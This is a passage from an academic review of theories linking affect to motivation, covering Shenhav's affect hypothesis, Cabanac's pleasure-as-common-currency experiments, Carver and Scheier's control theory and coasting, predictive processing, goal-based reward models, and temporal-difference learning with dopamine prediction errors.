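Other evidence fits this view less easily. *The hedonic expectancy gap* (2026) reports that, in meta-analyses, anticipated affect often predicts people's intentions at least as well as their beliefs about an action's usefulness do. If affect is the only value, those beliefs should influence intentions only through the feelings they produce. A study that measured those feelings well and found that the beliefs still had a separate influence on intentions would count against Shenhav's view.

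If someone pursued an outcome that she knew to be good but felt nothing about, that would count against the view that only expected feeling drives action. Psychologists have ways of separating this kind of knowledge from feeling. Itkes, Kimchi and colleagues (2017), in *Dissociating Affective and Semantic Valence*, repeatedly showed 50 people the same emotional pictures while recording their heart rate and facial muscle activity. Half of the participants rated how they felt, and half rated how pleasant or unpleasant the picture was. Researchers could use a similar procedure to dull the feeling while leaving the knowledge intact, then see whether people's choices follow the feeling or the knowledge.

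Like hedonism, the hypothesis becomes hard to test if its defenders can explain away every counterexample, here by classifying any action without affect as a habit or as rule-following. Shenhav could avoid this by defining both categories in advance. Psychologists often identify a habit by checking whether the behavior continues after its outcome has lost its value. If a person promptly adjusted an action to such a change but showed no affective response to the outcome, Shenhav could not dismiss the action as a habit.

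An objection from Rosa Cao at the 2026 seminar concerned how much the hypothesis adds. She asked whether people can be wrong about how they feel, since no fact in the world corresponds to a feeling the way an object corresponds to a visual perception. Shenhav said that people cannot be wrong about a current feeling but often mispredict the situation they will be in. For example, someone looking forward to a holiday may forget that she will still have to get her children ready every morning. If he is right, describing a future day in detail should remove much of the error in people's forecasts.

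Cao also asked why a researcher in reinforcement learning, the study of how programs and animals learn which actions earn reward, could not simply make maximising affect the goal. Shenhav granted that his view is not a radical departure for anyone already committed to a single value function. But he said that standard models require the value of every possible action in advance, whereas his requires only a few predicted outcomes and how they would feel. Cao replied that people would then seem to need the same impossible foreknowledge about outcomes. Shenhav answered that people work only with the states that perception makes available at the time. This makes the computation easier but doesn't explain how people come to think of the right outcomes, which Shenhav admits in the paper is poorly understood by psychologists.

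### Trading cold against fatigue, and pain against money

The physiologist Michel Cabanac had earlier tested whether people use pleasure to settle conflicts between different needs. An animal cannot eat and sleep at once, so its brain has to rank the two. Cabanac (1991) argued that this requires a common currency, a single scale for comparing unlike options, and that the currency is pleasure. Suppose one action would raise a person's pleasure from *a* to *A*, another would lower it from *B* to *b*, and she must do either both or neither. On Cabanac's theory, she will do both if *A* + *b* is greater than *a* + *B*.

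He and Jacques LeBlanc tested this by having people in swimsuits and tennis shoes walk on a treadmill at 3 km/h in a climate chamber. The participants tried 25 combinations of temperature (5 to 25°C) and slope (level to 24 percent). For each combination, they rated separately how pleasant or unpleasant the temperature and the exercise were, and the experimenters added the two ratings. In other sessions, the experimenters fixed either the temperature or the slope and let people adjust the other. People chose cool air when the slope was steep and steep slopes when the air was cold. After an hour, they had settled on conditions with high summed ratings.

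These choices also kept their bodies at a suitable temperature, because climbing generates heat. So a mechanism that regulates body temperature might have produced both the choices and the ratings. Cabanac's later experiment with a video game is better evidence for his view because playing the game served no bodily need. Twelve people took part in three sessions:

- They played the game for an hour and rated how pleasant it was every five minutes.
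- They sat in the chamber while the temperature fell from 25 to 7°C over an hour, and rated how pleasant or unpleasant it was.
- They played in the cooling chamber and could leave whenever they liked.

Cabanac predicted that each person would leave when the ratings from the first two sessions added up to zero. The correlation between predicted and actual times was about 0.98. People stayed roughly three to five minutes longer than predicted, which he attributed to the time needed for the displeasure of the cold to clearly exceed the pleasure of the game. Their heart rate, blood pressure and body temperature did not predict when they left. It is striking that the two sets of ratings cancelled out so closely, because he had told people only to use positive numbers for pleasure and negative numbers for displeasure.

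In *Money versus pain*, Cabanac (1986) paid ten men to hold a sitting position against a wall without a seat. Pain began after about 15 seconds and increased steadily. The pay varied between sessions, from 0.2 to 7.8 francs per 20 seconds, with each rate 2.5 times the one below it. The time the men held out rose with the logarithm of the pay, so each 2.5-fold increase added about the same amount of time. Since pain grew steadily with time, each increase also added about the same amount to the pain they would accept. Cabanac measured pain but not the pleasure of expecting the money. He assumed that the men stopped when the pain outweighed that pleasure, so the experiment shows that people trade pain against money in an orderly way, but not that they use pleasure to do it.

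Rats make similar trades. Cabanac and Johnson gave rats ordinary food in a warm shelter and put tastier food 16 metres away, in turbulent air at −15°C. The rats ran out for short meals and hurried back to get warm, even though some got frostbite. They ate up to half of their daily food in the cold.

The video-game result shows that felt pleasure can predict a choice very accurately when little else is at stake. The players were only weighing the fun of the game against the discomfort of the cold. Cabanac extended the conclusion to all motives, but people caring for a child or keeping a promise may have other reasons for what they do. Surveys that compare choices with expected happiness are a better test of such cases.

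Feelings may also change as a result of the choice. In *Subjective utility moderates bidirectional effects of conflicting motivations on pain perception* (2017), volunteers decided whether to accept a painful electric shock with a reward or refuse both. When the choice was difficult, those who accepted felt the shock as less intense, and those who refused felt it as more intense. People's ratings from separate sessions may therefore not match what they feel during the conflict.

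### Whether there is a common currency, and whether it is felt

The philosopher Spurrett (2014) distinguishes two claims researchers make about common currencies. The first is that an agent's choices are consistent enough for an observer to rank its options on a single scale. The second is that something inside the agent represents value on such a scale and helps to produce the choices. Cabanac's results support the first claim, but an orderly pattern can arise without any inner scale. For example, giant sea slugs eat almost any animal matter they come across, including other slugs' eggs, but they do not eat their own eggs while laying them. A hormone released during laying stops their mouths from moving, which produces behavior that looks like a sensible weighing of food against offspring.

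Brain imaging provides more direct evidence for an inner scale. When people evaluate very different things, such as food and money, activity in the same few brain regions tracks how much they value each one. The main regions, according to the conference abstract *Is valence a unitary and amodal natural kind?* (2026), are the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the orbitofrontal cortex, both at the front of the brain, and the ventral striatum. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, Rolls (2025) also links the orbitofrontal cortex to feeling. On his theory, hunger makes food more rewarding and more pleasant at the same time.

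But the abstract's author thinks researchers have confused the felt quality of an experience with its abstract value. Some of the brain activity associated with pleasantness is specific to one sense. For instance, most of the activity associated with pleasant and unpleasant tastes differs from the activity associated with pleasant and unpleasant sights. The activity that the senses share overlaps heavily with the activity found when people compare options, and the author concludes that this shared part represents abstract value. If so, the imaging evidence supports a common currency but gives no reason to think that the currency is a feeling. The overlap does not settle the matter, since one region can do several jobs and we would also expect the overlap if Rolls is right.

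Pober argues in *Non-Experiential Evaluation* that unfelt processes could play the role Shenhav gives to feelings. He cites an experiment in which Piotr Winkielman, Kent Berridge and Julia Wilbarger flashed happy or angry faces too briefly for people to notice. Participants reported no change in how they felt, but thirsty participants then poured more of a fruit drink after happy faces and less after angry ones. In a second experiment, people rated the drink as tastier and worth more money after happy faces. Shenhav could reply that people easily miss slight feelings when reporting how they feel, especially as he counts small variations around neutral as affect. But the more unreported feelings he allows, the less his hypothesis is about feelings in the ordinary sense.

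Pober also points out that a feeling lasts only as long as it is felt, so it cannot by itself store what an animal has learned about food or danger. The brain's reward system does store values, and Pober infers that this system was probably the first common currency to evolve. This argument is about origins, and Shenhav can accept that the brain stores a tendency to feel a certain way about each outcome. He would still have to show that the feeling contributes something to the choice that the stored value does not.

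Shenhav's hypothesis does not require the brain to convert all feelings to a common currency. In the 2024 paper, he suggests that each feeling might directly strengthen or weaken particular actions. He doubts that people can feel the difference in value between sushi and tacos for dinner, and he thinks that brain signals that look like comparisons may represent each option separately, or the prospect of choosing badly. When two actions are incompatible, the stronger tendency to act still has to prevail. The tendencies must therefore be comparable in strength, but this competition might happen only in the systems that control movement. In 2026 he seems to have moved closer to the standard view. Hadi reports that when Eli Sennesh asked at the seminar why the brain could not pursue several objectives at once, Shenhav said that there can be many values but that they all share a single value code.

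### Hedonism without forecasts

The psychologist David Williams revived hedonism in a different form in *Darwinian Hedonism and the Epidemic of Unhealthy Behavior* (2019) to explain why people smoke, overeat and skip exercise when they know better. His central idea is "hedonic motivation", which *Guidelines for assessment of affect-related constructs* (2023) defines as a felt desire to do something that previously brought immediate pleasure or relief, or a felt dread of doing something that previously brought immediate displeasure. The desire arises automatically and depends on how the action felt before, not on a prediction of how it will feel this time.

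Exercise is a good test case because it often feels bad during the activity, but people nearly always feel better afterwards. *Affective Determinants of Physical Activity* (Stevens, Baldwin and colleagues, 2020), a review that Williams co-wrote, describes four studies of how people felt during exercise. In all four, those who felt better went on to exercise more. But only two of nine studies found a link between later exercise and how people felt just after finishing. In another study, of 82 adults who were not very active, each additional point of pleasant feeling during activity was associated with about five more minutes of daily activity a year later.

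This pattern fits a theory on which immediate pleasure matters most. If people weighed all the pleasure they could expect, the reliable good feeling after exercise should draw more of them to the gym. Shenhav could explain the results by saying that the discomfort of starting is nearer and so more salient. Also, if almost everyone feels better after exercise, the feeling may vary too little between people to predict who comes back. And fitter people may both enjoy exercise more and do more of it.

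Unlike Shenhav, David Williams accepts a second kind of motivation, which comes from reflecting on goals and long-term consequences. A man can dread his run and go anyway because he wants to live longer. According to the 2023 guidelines, however, no self-report measure yet distinguishes hedonic from reflective motivation, partly because everyday language has no separate words for them.

His theory also differs from motivational hedonism as defined here. A smoker who craves a cigarette because of past pleasure may want the cigarette rather than the pleasure, and she may want it even if she expects to enjoy it very little. The theory is closer to what Garson calls reinforcement hedonism.

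## Affect as a signal of progress toward goals

Shenhav uses feelings to explain why people have the goals they do, but the psychologists Charles Carver and Michael Scheier tried to explain the feelings themselves, starting from goals. They borrowed their central idea from engineering. A thermostat compares the temperature of a room with a set value and turns on the heating if the room is too cold. Carver and Scheier thought that people pursue goals in much the same way, by comparing their situation with the one they want, acting to reduce the difference, and then comparing again.

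This first loop keeps a person heading toward her goal, but it does not produce feelings. Carver and Scheier, in *Control Processes and Affect*, a chapter of their 1998 book, attribute feelings to a second loop. It monitors how fast the first loop is closing the gap and compares that speed with a reference rate, which may be the progress a person expects, needs or wants to make. Progress below the reference rate feels bad, progress above it feels good, and progress that matches it produces little feeling either way. If *D* is the distance to the goal and *r* is the reference rate, then:

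affect = (rate at which *D* is shrinking) − *r*

So the thirsty walker will feel good about her progress only if she is getting closer to the spring faster than she expected. If the path turns out to be steep and overgrown, she may feel frustrated even though every step brings her nearer to the water.

### A translator with two deadlines

Suppose a translator is working on a report and a novel. She has ten pages of the report left and two days to do them, so she needs to translate five pages a day. She has 360 pages of the novel left and 90 days, so she needs to do four a day.

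| | Pages left | Needed per day | Done yesterday | Done today | Today's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 10 | 5 | 8 | 3 | −2 |
| Novel | 360 | 4 | 2 | 8 | +4 |

A writer has almost finished a report but feels bad about it because she has slowed down. Her novel will take another three months, but she feels good about it. Yesterday she felt the opposite about each, although her daily targets were the same and the amount of work left on each has changed little since then.

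Today she spent three hours on the report and four on the novel. If she moves two hours from the novel to the report and works at the same speeds, she will do five pages of the report and four of the novel. Both errors will then be zero, and she will not feel much about either job.

If she were trying to feel as good as possible, we would not expect her to move the two hours. If her feelings about the two jobs simply add up, the move takes her from +2 to zero, while spending all seven hours on the novel would give her +5 (+10 for the novel and −5 for the report). A hedonist can reply that she is avoiding the misery of a missed deadline, but control theory explains the change without assuming that she forecasts any feelings.

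### Whether faster progress feels better

Psychologists already knew that people's satisfaction with an outcome depends on how good it is and how it compares with some reference level. Hsee and Abelson (1991), in *Velocity Relation*, added that satisfaction also depends on how fast the outcome is changing. When asked to choose between imaginary situations, people preferred improvement to stability and stability to decline. For example, they preferred a salary that started at $75,000 and rose by 5 percent a year to a constant $100,000, even when the constant salary paid more in total, as it would for the first twelve years.

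These choices are only indirect evidence for control theory. They were hypothetical, and a rising salary is not clearly progress toward a fixed goal, since people may raise their goals along with their pay. Level also mattered, as well as speed. *The Relative Weighting of Position and Velocity in Satisfaction*, a questionnaire study, found that people gave speed more weight relative to level when the question was framed in terms of change, or when the outcome was under a person's control. They also gave speed more weight for activities rewarding in themselves than for activities that were means to something else. This last result is a little awkward for a theory mainly about working toward goals.

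*Velocity Toward Goal Attainment in Immediate Experience as a Determinant of Affect* (Lawrence, Carver and Scheier, 2002) tested the theory more directly. The researchers gave people an ambiguous task and controlled the feedback on how well they were doing. Everyone ended with the same score, but some people's scores had risen to that level, some had fallen to it, and others had stayed there throughout. People's moods improved if their scores had risen and worsened if they had fallen. Since everyone finished equally far from the goal, distance alone cannot explain the difference in mood.

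However, fast progress may please people because it makes them more confident that they will succeed. *The Impact of Goal Progress Velocity on Affect* points out that earlier research had mostly studied people who were unsure whether they would reach their goal. The translator may enjoy her eight pages because she now thinks she will finish the novel on time. To separate the two explanations, researchers need tasks that people know they will complete regardless of their speed.

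Progress and mood are also correlated in everyday life. *Velocity Explains the Links between Personality States and Affect* (2017) describes two studies in which people reported on their goals and moods over two weeks. They felt better when they thought they were making faster progress, though a good mood may also make progress seem faster. Some evidence supports the reference rate too. Organisational psychologists asked employees how quickly their jobs were improving and how quickly they wanted them to improve, and the gap between the two predicted job satisfaction. The psychologists also found that distance from a goal mattered less to people who were approaching it quickly.

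### Coasting

*Cybernetic Control Processes and the Self-Regulation of Behavior* identifies two predictions that distinguish Carver and Scheier's theory from its rivals. One is that people can feel good or bad both when approaching something and when avoiding it. For example, a student trying not to fail a course feels relieved when her marks rise well above the pass mark and anxious when they do not.

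The other prediction is that people put less effort into a goal when they feel good about it, which Carver and Scheier call coasting. Most psychologists would expect the opposite. According to Fredrickson (2001), numerous theorists hold that positive affect encourages people to approach things or to continue what they are doing. She even cites Carver and Scheier for the claim about continuing.

Coasting follows from the way the second loop works. The loop is like cruise control, which adds power when a car is going too slowly and reduces it when the car is going too fast. If bad feeling signals that progress is too slow, it should lead to more effort, and if good feeling signals that progress is faster than necessary, it should lead to less. Carver and Scheier thought coasting was useful because people have many goals at once, and effort saved on one can go to another. The translator feels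 good about her progress on the novel, so she eases off and has time for the report.

In *On the mechanics of goal striving*, Thürmer, Scheier and Carver tested this by having people decide whether strings of letters were words. They promised participants a bonus for reaching both a target number of correct answers and a target number of fast ones. Halfway through, participants received randomly assigned feedback that they were ahead or behind on one of these goals. Those told they were ahead on a goal then did worse on it and better on the other.

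A sensible person who hears that she has correct answers to spare might speed up without any help from her feelings. The case for control theory therefore depends on whether affect helped cause the change in behavior. The first experiment found that good feedback made people feel better, and the second found that affect helped cause both coasting and switching. When the researchers compared each person's performance before and after the feedback, the results were weaker, and two of the expected differences disappeared, one in speed and one in accuracy.

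*Pushing and Coasting in Dynamic Goal Pursuit* tested for coasting outside the laboratory. People with and without bipolar disorder answered questions about three of their own goals, three times a day for 21 days. They tended to put less effort into a goal after unexpectedly good progress on it. The researchers had predicted that people with bipolar disorder would coast less, because earlier work had linked the disorder to a strong drive toward goals.

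Eunjin Seo and Erika Patall studied students' daily emotions and effort, and concluded that feeling proud one day may lead people to coast the next. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, they give the example of Ernest Hemingway, who enjoyed going fishing after a day when he had written a lot. He also kept a daily count of his words "so as not to kid" himself.

However, good feeling seems to reduce effort mainly when people are close to their goal. *Dynamics of multiple-goal pursuit*, which reports a diary study and two experiments, found that feeling good about their progress can lead people to ease off when they are close. When they still have a long way to go, it can make success seem more likely, so they try harder. Bad feelings can spur on people who have nearly finished and discourage those who have barely begun. Carver and Scheier's theory can accommodate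 some of this, because they also thought that people who lose confidence in success tend to give up.

Effort may also depend on the kind of good feeling. *How Positive Affect Modulates Proactive Control* found that people in a mildly pleasant, calm state made less use of cues that could help them prepare for the next part of a task, while people in a pleasant, excited state seemed to prepare more. The paper suggests that the calm group may have been coasting. If so, how hard people try depends on more than whether they feel good or bad.

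### Falling prediction error

Some researchers have applied the same idea to everything the brain does, including seeing and hearing. According to their theory, predictive processing, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and tries to reduce the mismatch between prediction and input, either by changing the prediction or by acting to make it come true. Theorists call the mismatch a prediction error, but it can concern any input, not only reward. Evolution has fixed some predictions, such as that the body will be warm and hydrated. The walker's thirst is an error of this kind, and she reduces it by drinking.

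Mateus Joffily and Giorgio Coricelli proposed in 2013 that valence depends on how quickly free energy is falling. Free energy, *F*, is roughly a measure of how badly the brain's model fits its input. In symbols, valence is −d*F*/d*t*, which is positive when *F* is falling and negative when it is rising. Van de Cruys (2017), in *Affective Value in the Predictive Mind*, makes a similar proposal about prediction error, *E*:

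valence = −d*E*/d*t*

If the error falls from 10 to 6 in a minute, valence is +4. If it rises from 1 to 3, valence is −2, even though 3 is a smaller error than 6.

People reduce prediction errors all the time, for instance by walking down a street, and usually feel little while doing so. Van de Cruys therefore follows Carver and Scheier in suggesting that people also come to expect a certain rate of reduction, and that strong emotions arise when the actual rate differs from it. The equation is the same as before, with prediction error in place of distance to a goal. *Active Inference in Psychology and Psychiatry* also notes that this family of theories has much in common with control theory.

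The new version covers pleasures that do not seem to involve progress toward any ordinary goal. A baby enjoys peekaboo until she has fully learned that the face will come back, and then there is no error left to reduce. A joke creates confusion and then resolves it faster than the listener expected. Van de Cruys also cites an experiment by Nathalie Schouppe and colleagues in which people saw colour words, some printed in a conflicting colour. People find such conflicts mildly unpleasant, but they showed more positive affect after resolving one than after responding to a word that matched its ink. In another study he cites, monkeys worked for cues that signalled which reward was coming, even though the cues did not change the reward. This shows that monkeys want information, but not that getting it feels good.

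A common objection to predictive processing is that it implies people should want to sit in a dark room, where they would make very few prediction errors. Van de Cruys replies that a person in a dark room soon gets hungry and bored, because she expects to eat and to do things. If valence depends on how fast her predictions improve, she also gets no lasting pleasure from the room, since she has nothing left to learn there.

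A toothache that stays equally bad all afternoon is harder to explain. The error is not rising, so the simplest formula gives a valence of zero, but the tooth still hurts. Adding an expected rate helps, because the person may expect to be recovering when she is not. But Van de Cruys thinks people learn what rate to expect. Someone who has had the same pain for a year should therefore stop expecting improvement and stop minding the pain, but many people with chronic pain never stop minding it.

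Van de Cruys also has to explain how wanting something differs from merely expecting it. He mentions an objection by Samuel Gershman and Nathaniel Daw, who asked whether someone who has always been poor should refuse a winning lottery ticket because wealth would be unexpected. He answers that she also has deeper expectations, such as being well fed and providing for her family, which the money would help fulfil. He admits that the distinction between likely and desired states needs more work. His reply seems plausible, but it depends on treating some predictions as fixed standards that the person tries to meet, which makes them very much like goals.

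### Computing reward from goals

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from a number called reward, and someone has to decide what earns it. A program that plays a video game can use the game's score as its reward, but an animal that eats an apple gets no score. It only tastes the apple and has to work out what it is worth. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?* (2019), call this the "reward paradox". Building on a model by Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin, they suggest that animals and people compute reward from how much closer an action brings them to their goals.

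On this model, a person has a desired level, or setpoint, for each of her needs. Suppose the walker is 4 units short of water and 3 units short of food. Her overall distance from her setpoints is the hypotenuse of a right-angled triangle with those two sides, √(4² + 3²) = 5. The reward for an action is the distance before it minus the distance after it. One unit of water reduces the distance to √(3² + 3²), or about 4.24, for a reward of 0.76. One unit of food reduces it to about 4.47, for a reward of 0.53, so she should drink first.

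If she keeps drinking, the next three units of water are worth about 0.64, 0.44 and 0.16. Each is worth less than the last because hunger makes up more and more of the remaining distance, which also explains why she would eventually prefer a sandwich. The model describes value, not feeling, but its reward is the progress term in Carver and Scheier's equation, without the reference rate.

Juechems and Summerfield think people also acquire setpoints for things like money, health and social status. When a student decides to become a lawyer, for example, passing her exams and staying home to study become valuable to her. They cite research on New York taxi drivers who tended to go home once they had earned a certain amount, even on days when customers were plentiful. A driver trying to earn as much as possible for his time would have worked longer on those days.

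Juechems and colleagues tested the idea in a brain-imaging experiment in which people managed a virtual zoo. Participants chose between offers of lions and elephants, and their pay depended on whichever animal they had fewer of, so two lions and six elephants earned them two units. Their choices depended on both the size of the offers and the current imbalance. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked how much a choice corrected the imbalance, regardless of the total number of animals. This suggests that the brain can represent value as progress toward a balance between goals. But the pay rule made balance profitable, so the experiment does not show that people's own goals work this way.

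### Emotions as part of pursuing goals

The psychologist Agnes Moors uses goals to explain emotional behaviour as well. On her goal-directed theory, a person notices a gap between their situation and a goal, such as staying alive, and chooses the action that seems most likely to close it. They then see what happens and begin the cycle again. A person runs from a bear for the same sort of reason that they take an umbrella when it rains. On a common view, by contrast, the bear causes fear and fear causes the running. Carruthers disagrees with Moors. He thinks that judging the bear to be dangerous triggers the running directly.

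Moors concludes that science can do without emotion as a separate category. Her 2026 paper *Why goal-directed cycles still explain most phenomena called emotions* replies to five commentaries. One, by Stussi and colleagues, placed more emphasis on epistemic goals, or goals of finding things out. The other four, by Scarantino, Bonard, Pacherie and Prinz, resisted the conclusion that emotions are not a separate category. Someone could agree with these four and still explain behavior by goals, for example by accepting that people run from bears because they want to stay alive.

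Goal-based theories differ on whether feelings depend on distance from the goal or speed towards it. In *A Computational Implementation of a Goal-Directed Theory of Affect*, bad feeling is proportional to the remaining distance times the goal's importance. The translator should then feel worse about the novel than about the report, unless the report matters to her more than 36 times as much. Lawrence and colleagues' experiment favours speed, since people who were equally far from the goal felt differently. But distance seems to matter too. *Divergent effects of distance versus velocity disturbances on emotional experiences*, by Beck, Scholer and Hughes, distinguishes setbacks that change the remaining distance, such as losing ten finished pages, from those that change speed, such as a slow computer. As the title indicates, the two kinds have different emotional effects.

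Whether people have a separate feeling about each goal is also unsettled. *Affect is the Evaluative Context for the Brain's Shifting Goals* (2025) describes affect as a conscious experience that changes from moment to moment, guides what people do, and provides the context in which the brain's goals shift. In Carver and Scheier's theory, the translator can feel bad about the report and good about the novel at the same time. If she has only one overall feeling, a theorist has to explain how the two errors combine and how she can tell which job needs more work.

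### Pleasures without a prior goal

Some pleasures, like that of a cool breeze, do not depend on an earlier desire. This is a problem both for theories that treat affect as a signal of progress toward goals and for Butler's argument about food and stones. Older theories in which animals act only to reduce needs faced a similar problem, because animals will keep eating after experimenters have put food directly into their stomachs, and will drink water sweetened with saccharin, which does not nourish them.

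Juechems and Summerfield mention other explanations of these findings but accept that liking alone drives some behaviour. People buy shoes on impulse, take another bite of dessert when full, and stay at a party after doing their social duty. This concession is substantial because it means that some value does not come from closing a gap. A defender of the theory could instead suppose a hidden goal for each pleasure, as Duncker's hormist did, but that would make the theory very hard to refute.

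Predictive processing explains some of these cases better. People tend to like pictures and words that are easy to take in, and Van de Cruys attributes this to how quickly such pictures and words reduce prediction errors. The same explanation might work for a melody or a sunset. It is much less convincing for sugar, which tastes good even to someone who has just eaten the same sweet and knows exactly how it will taste.

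### What sets the goals

Juechems and Summerfield recognise that if reward is progress toward a goal, it would be circular to say that people originally chose all their goals for the reward. They can say that evolution fixed the setpoints for hunger and thirst, but that does not explain why someone wants to climb a mountain or become a lawyer. They suggest that people adopt some goals to satisfy simpler needs and pick up others from friends or advertising. But they admit that they do not know how people arrive at their goals, and suspect that the process is partly arbitrary.

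Carver and Scheier arranged goals in a hierarchy. A person who wants to be a good leader sets a goal of explaining her plans clearly, and to do that she sets a goal of preparing for tomorrow's meeting. The hierarchy explains where the lower goals come from, but not where the highest ones do.

The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi, known for his work on flow, a state of absorption, thought this omission distorted the whole theory. In *Flow and the Foundations of Positive Psychology*, Csikszentmihalyi (2014) argues that early in life people try to make their experience as good as possible, comparing it with past experience rather than measuring feedback mainly against goals. If he is right, feelings come first and goals develop out of them, which is closer to Shenhav's position. But a child who began by seeking good experiences could still grow up to want other things for their own sake,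 as Sidgwick's game player comes to want to win.

Goals also change in response to progress. Michael Campion and Robert Lord found that people were more likely to lower a goal after falling short of it several times in a row than after the same number of scattered failures. This fits control theory, since repeated failures with no improvement mean progress has stalled. The finding does not show that bad feelings caused this, because people may have concluded they were unlikely to succeed. But if feelings do help to revise goals, goals cannot be entirely prior to feelings, even if each feeling depends on the goal a person has at the time.

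## Affect as a reward signal for learning

The feelings that Carver and Scheier described change how hard a person works now, but feelings may also change what she does next time. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) traces this idea to the psychologist Edward Thorndike, who studied how cats solve puzzles by trial and error. He concluded that animals repeat actions that have led to pleasant outcomes and drop actions that have led to unpleasant ones. If he was right, pleasure could shape an animal's behavior without being its goal.

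### The temporal-difference rule

Modern versions of Thorndike's idea use reward, the number a program learns from, and prediction errors about reward. They add a value estimate, which is a forecast of all the reward still to come from a situation, usually with later rewards counting for less. In the 1980s, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto combined the three in the temporal-difference rule:

δ = *r* + γ*V*(next) − *V*(now)

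new *V*(now) = *V*(now) + αδ

δ is the prediction error and *r* is the reward just received. *V*(now) is the value of the situation the learner is leaving, and *V*(next) is the value of the one it is entering. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and the learning rate α sets how much each error changes the estimate. The learner can correct each estimate using the next one, so it does not have to wait for all the rewards to arrive.

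Suppose a walker spends six days crossing unfamiliar hills. Each day she gets thirsty and, at some unpredictable moment, hears what sounds like running water. On the first five days she finds the water and drinks, which gives a reward of 10 each time. On the sixth day the sound turns out to come from a road. The learning rate α is 0.5, the discount factor γ is 1, and the value of the walk before she hears anything stays at zero.

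| Day | Value of the sound beforehand | Error on hearing it | Reward | Error on arriving | New value of the sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | +10 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | +5 | 10 | +5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 7.5 | +7.5 | 10 | +2.5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 8.75 | +8.75 | 10 | +1.25 | 9.38 |
| 5 | 9.38 | +9.38 | 10 | +0.63 | 9.69 |
| 6 | 9.69 | +9.69 | 0 | −9.69 | 4.84 |

The water is as good on the fifth day as on the first, but the prediction error on reaching it has shrunk to a sixteenth of its original size. The positive error has moved to the sound, which now raises the expectation of water.

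Psychologists had evidence that animals learn from prediction errors before anyone recorded signals of those errors in the brain. If a light has always come before food and an experimenter then adds a sound, a rat learns almost nothing about the sound. The rat already expects food after the light, so there is no error to learn from. Leon Kamin discovered this effect and called it blocking.

### Dopamine

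*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) turned the rule into a theory of the brain by comparing it with recordings from single dopamine neurons in the midbrains of monkeys. In one task, a monkey got a drop of fruit juice for touching a lever after a small light came on. At first, most of the neurons fired a short burst when the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing fell below its usual rate when the juice was due.

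The walker's errors follow the same pattern, with a burst at the unexpected drink, then a burst at the sound instead, and a dip at the road. Between 55 and 80 percent of the neurons responded this way, and they responded similarly to juice and a piece of apple. A puff of air to the hand or a drop of salt water in the mouth did not produce the burst.

Later experiments showed that the bursts cause learning, which these recordings had not shown. As Dudhabhate and Costa recount, Steinberg and colleagues repeated the blocking experiment with rats and stimulated their dopamine neurons. The rats now learned about the redundant cue, as if the reward had surprised them.

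Other findings fit the theory less well. Dopamine release can climb steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, and some dopamine neurons respond when one reward replaces another of about the same value. Dopamine also contributes to learning when there is no reward. Dudhabhate and Costa think neuroscientists will probably either improve the temporal-difference account considerably or abandon it.

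Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, raised a further problem for temporal-difference theory. They played thirsty mice a short tone and then gave them sugar water. Mice that waited about a minute between trials needed 94 trials on average to learn that the tone predicted sugar water, while mice that waited ten minutes needed about nine. Both groups therefore took about the same total time to learn, although the first had ten times as many trials. The standard theory can accommodate this result if the second group is assigned a higher learning rate, but it doesn't explain why that rate should be ten times higher.

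Burke and colleagues think mice learn in retrospect, updating their record of which cues came before a reward whenever one arrives, but this is also disputed. Qian and colleagues found that surprise rewards weaken a mouse's trust in a cue more than extra rewards with their own cue do, which they took as evidence that the brain predicts forwards. According to *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, the mice may have generalised from one cue to the other, which would fit both accounts.

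The signal view requires only that pleasure and displeasure train the mind somehow, so it does not depend on how this argument is resolved. The outcome matters more for the view that pleasure is a particular term in the temporal-difference rule. Dopamine is also more closely linked to wanting than to liking, so dopamine bursts may not be pleasures.

### Which quantity pleasure would be

If pleasure is reward, the walker should enjoy the fifth drink as much as the first, provided she is equally thirsty. If pleasure is value, she should feel good from the moment she hears the water, and the feeling should end as she drinks, because no more reward is coming. If pleasure is prediction error, she should feel a burst of pleasure when she hears the water and almost nothing when she drinks.

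For bodily pleasures, reward is the most plausible of the three. Water tastes good to a thirsty person even when she knew exactly what she would get. An early post by Steven Byrnes, *Emotional valence vs RL reward*, develops this idea with a video game analogy. A character who walks through lava loses health every second until he gets out. Byrnes suggested that a state similarly feels bad if negative reward continues for as long as a person is in it. This explains how a toothache can hurt equally all afternoon, which was a problem for theories based on the rate of progress.

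Theorists have not settled which computations make an experience pleasant or painful. Campero (2024) lists thirteen proposals in *Report on Candidate Computational Indicators for Conscious Valenced Experience*. According to one, pain is the internal signal that the brain uses for reinforcement. According to another, the mind has a "critic" that evaluates how things are going and an "actor" that chooses what to do, and pleasure belongs to the critic.

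Pleasure may not correspond to a single quantity in reinforcement learning, because the word covers several feelings. The taste of water resembles reward, looking forward to it resembles value, and delight at finding a spring unexpectedly resembles a positive prediction error. Experiments on happiness are mainly relevant to the last two.

### Happiness in a gambling game

Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, had 26 people in a brain scanner make 150 choices between a guaranteed sum of money and a gamble. After every two or three choices, the researchers asked them how happy they were at that moment. The participants started with £20 and ended with an average of £28.51, but were no happier at the end than at the beginning.

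The researchers found that recent events predicted happiness much better than total earnings did. Their equation, with slightly different symbols, is:

happiness at trial *t* = *w*₀ + *w*₁ Σ *g*ᵗ⁻ʲ*C*ⱼ + *w*₂ Σ *g*ᵗ⁻ʲ*E*ⱼ + *w*₃ Σ *g*ᵗ⁻ʲδⱼ

Each sum runs over all trials *j* up to the present one. *C* is the guaranteed amount, if the person chose it. *E* is the gamble's average payout, if she chose the gamble, and δ is what she won minus that average. The weights *w* set how much each term counts, and *w*₀ is her baseline. The forgetting factor *g* makes older trials count for less. It averaged 0.61, so a pound won five trials ago had about 8 percent of the effect of a pound won just now.

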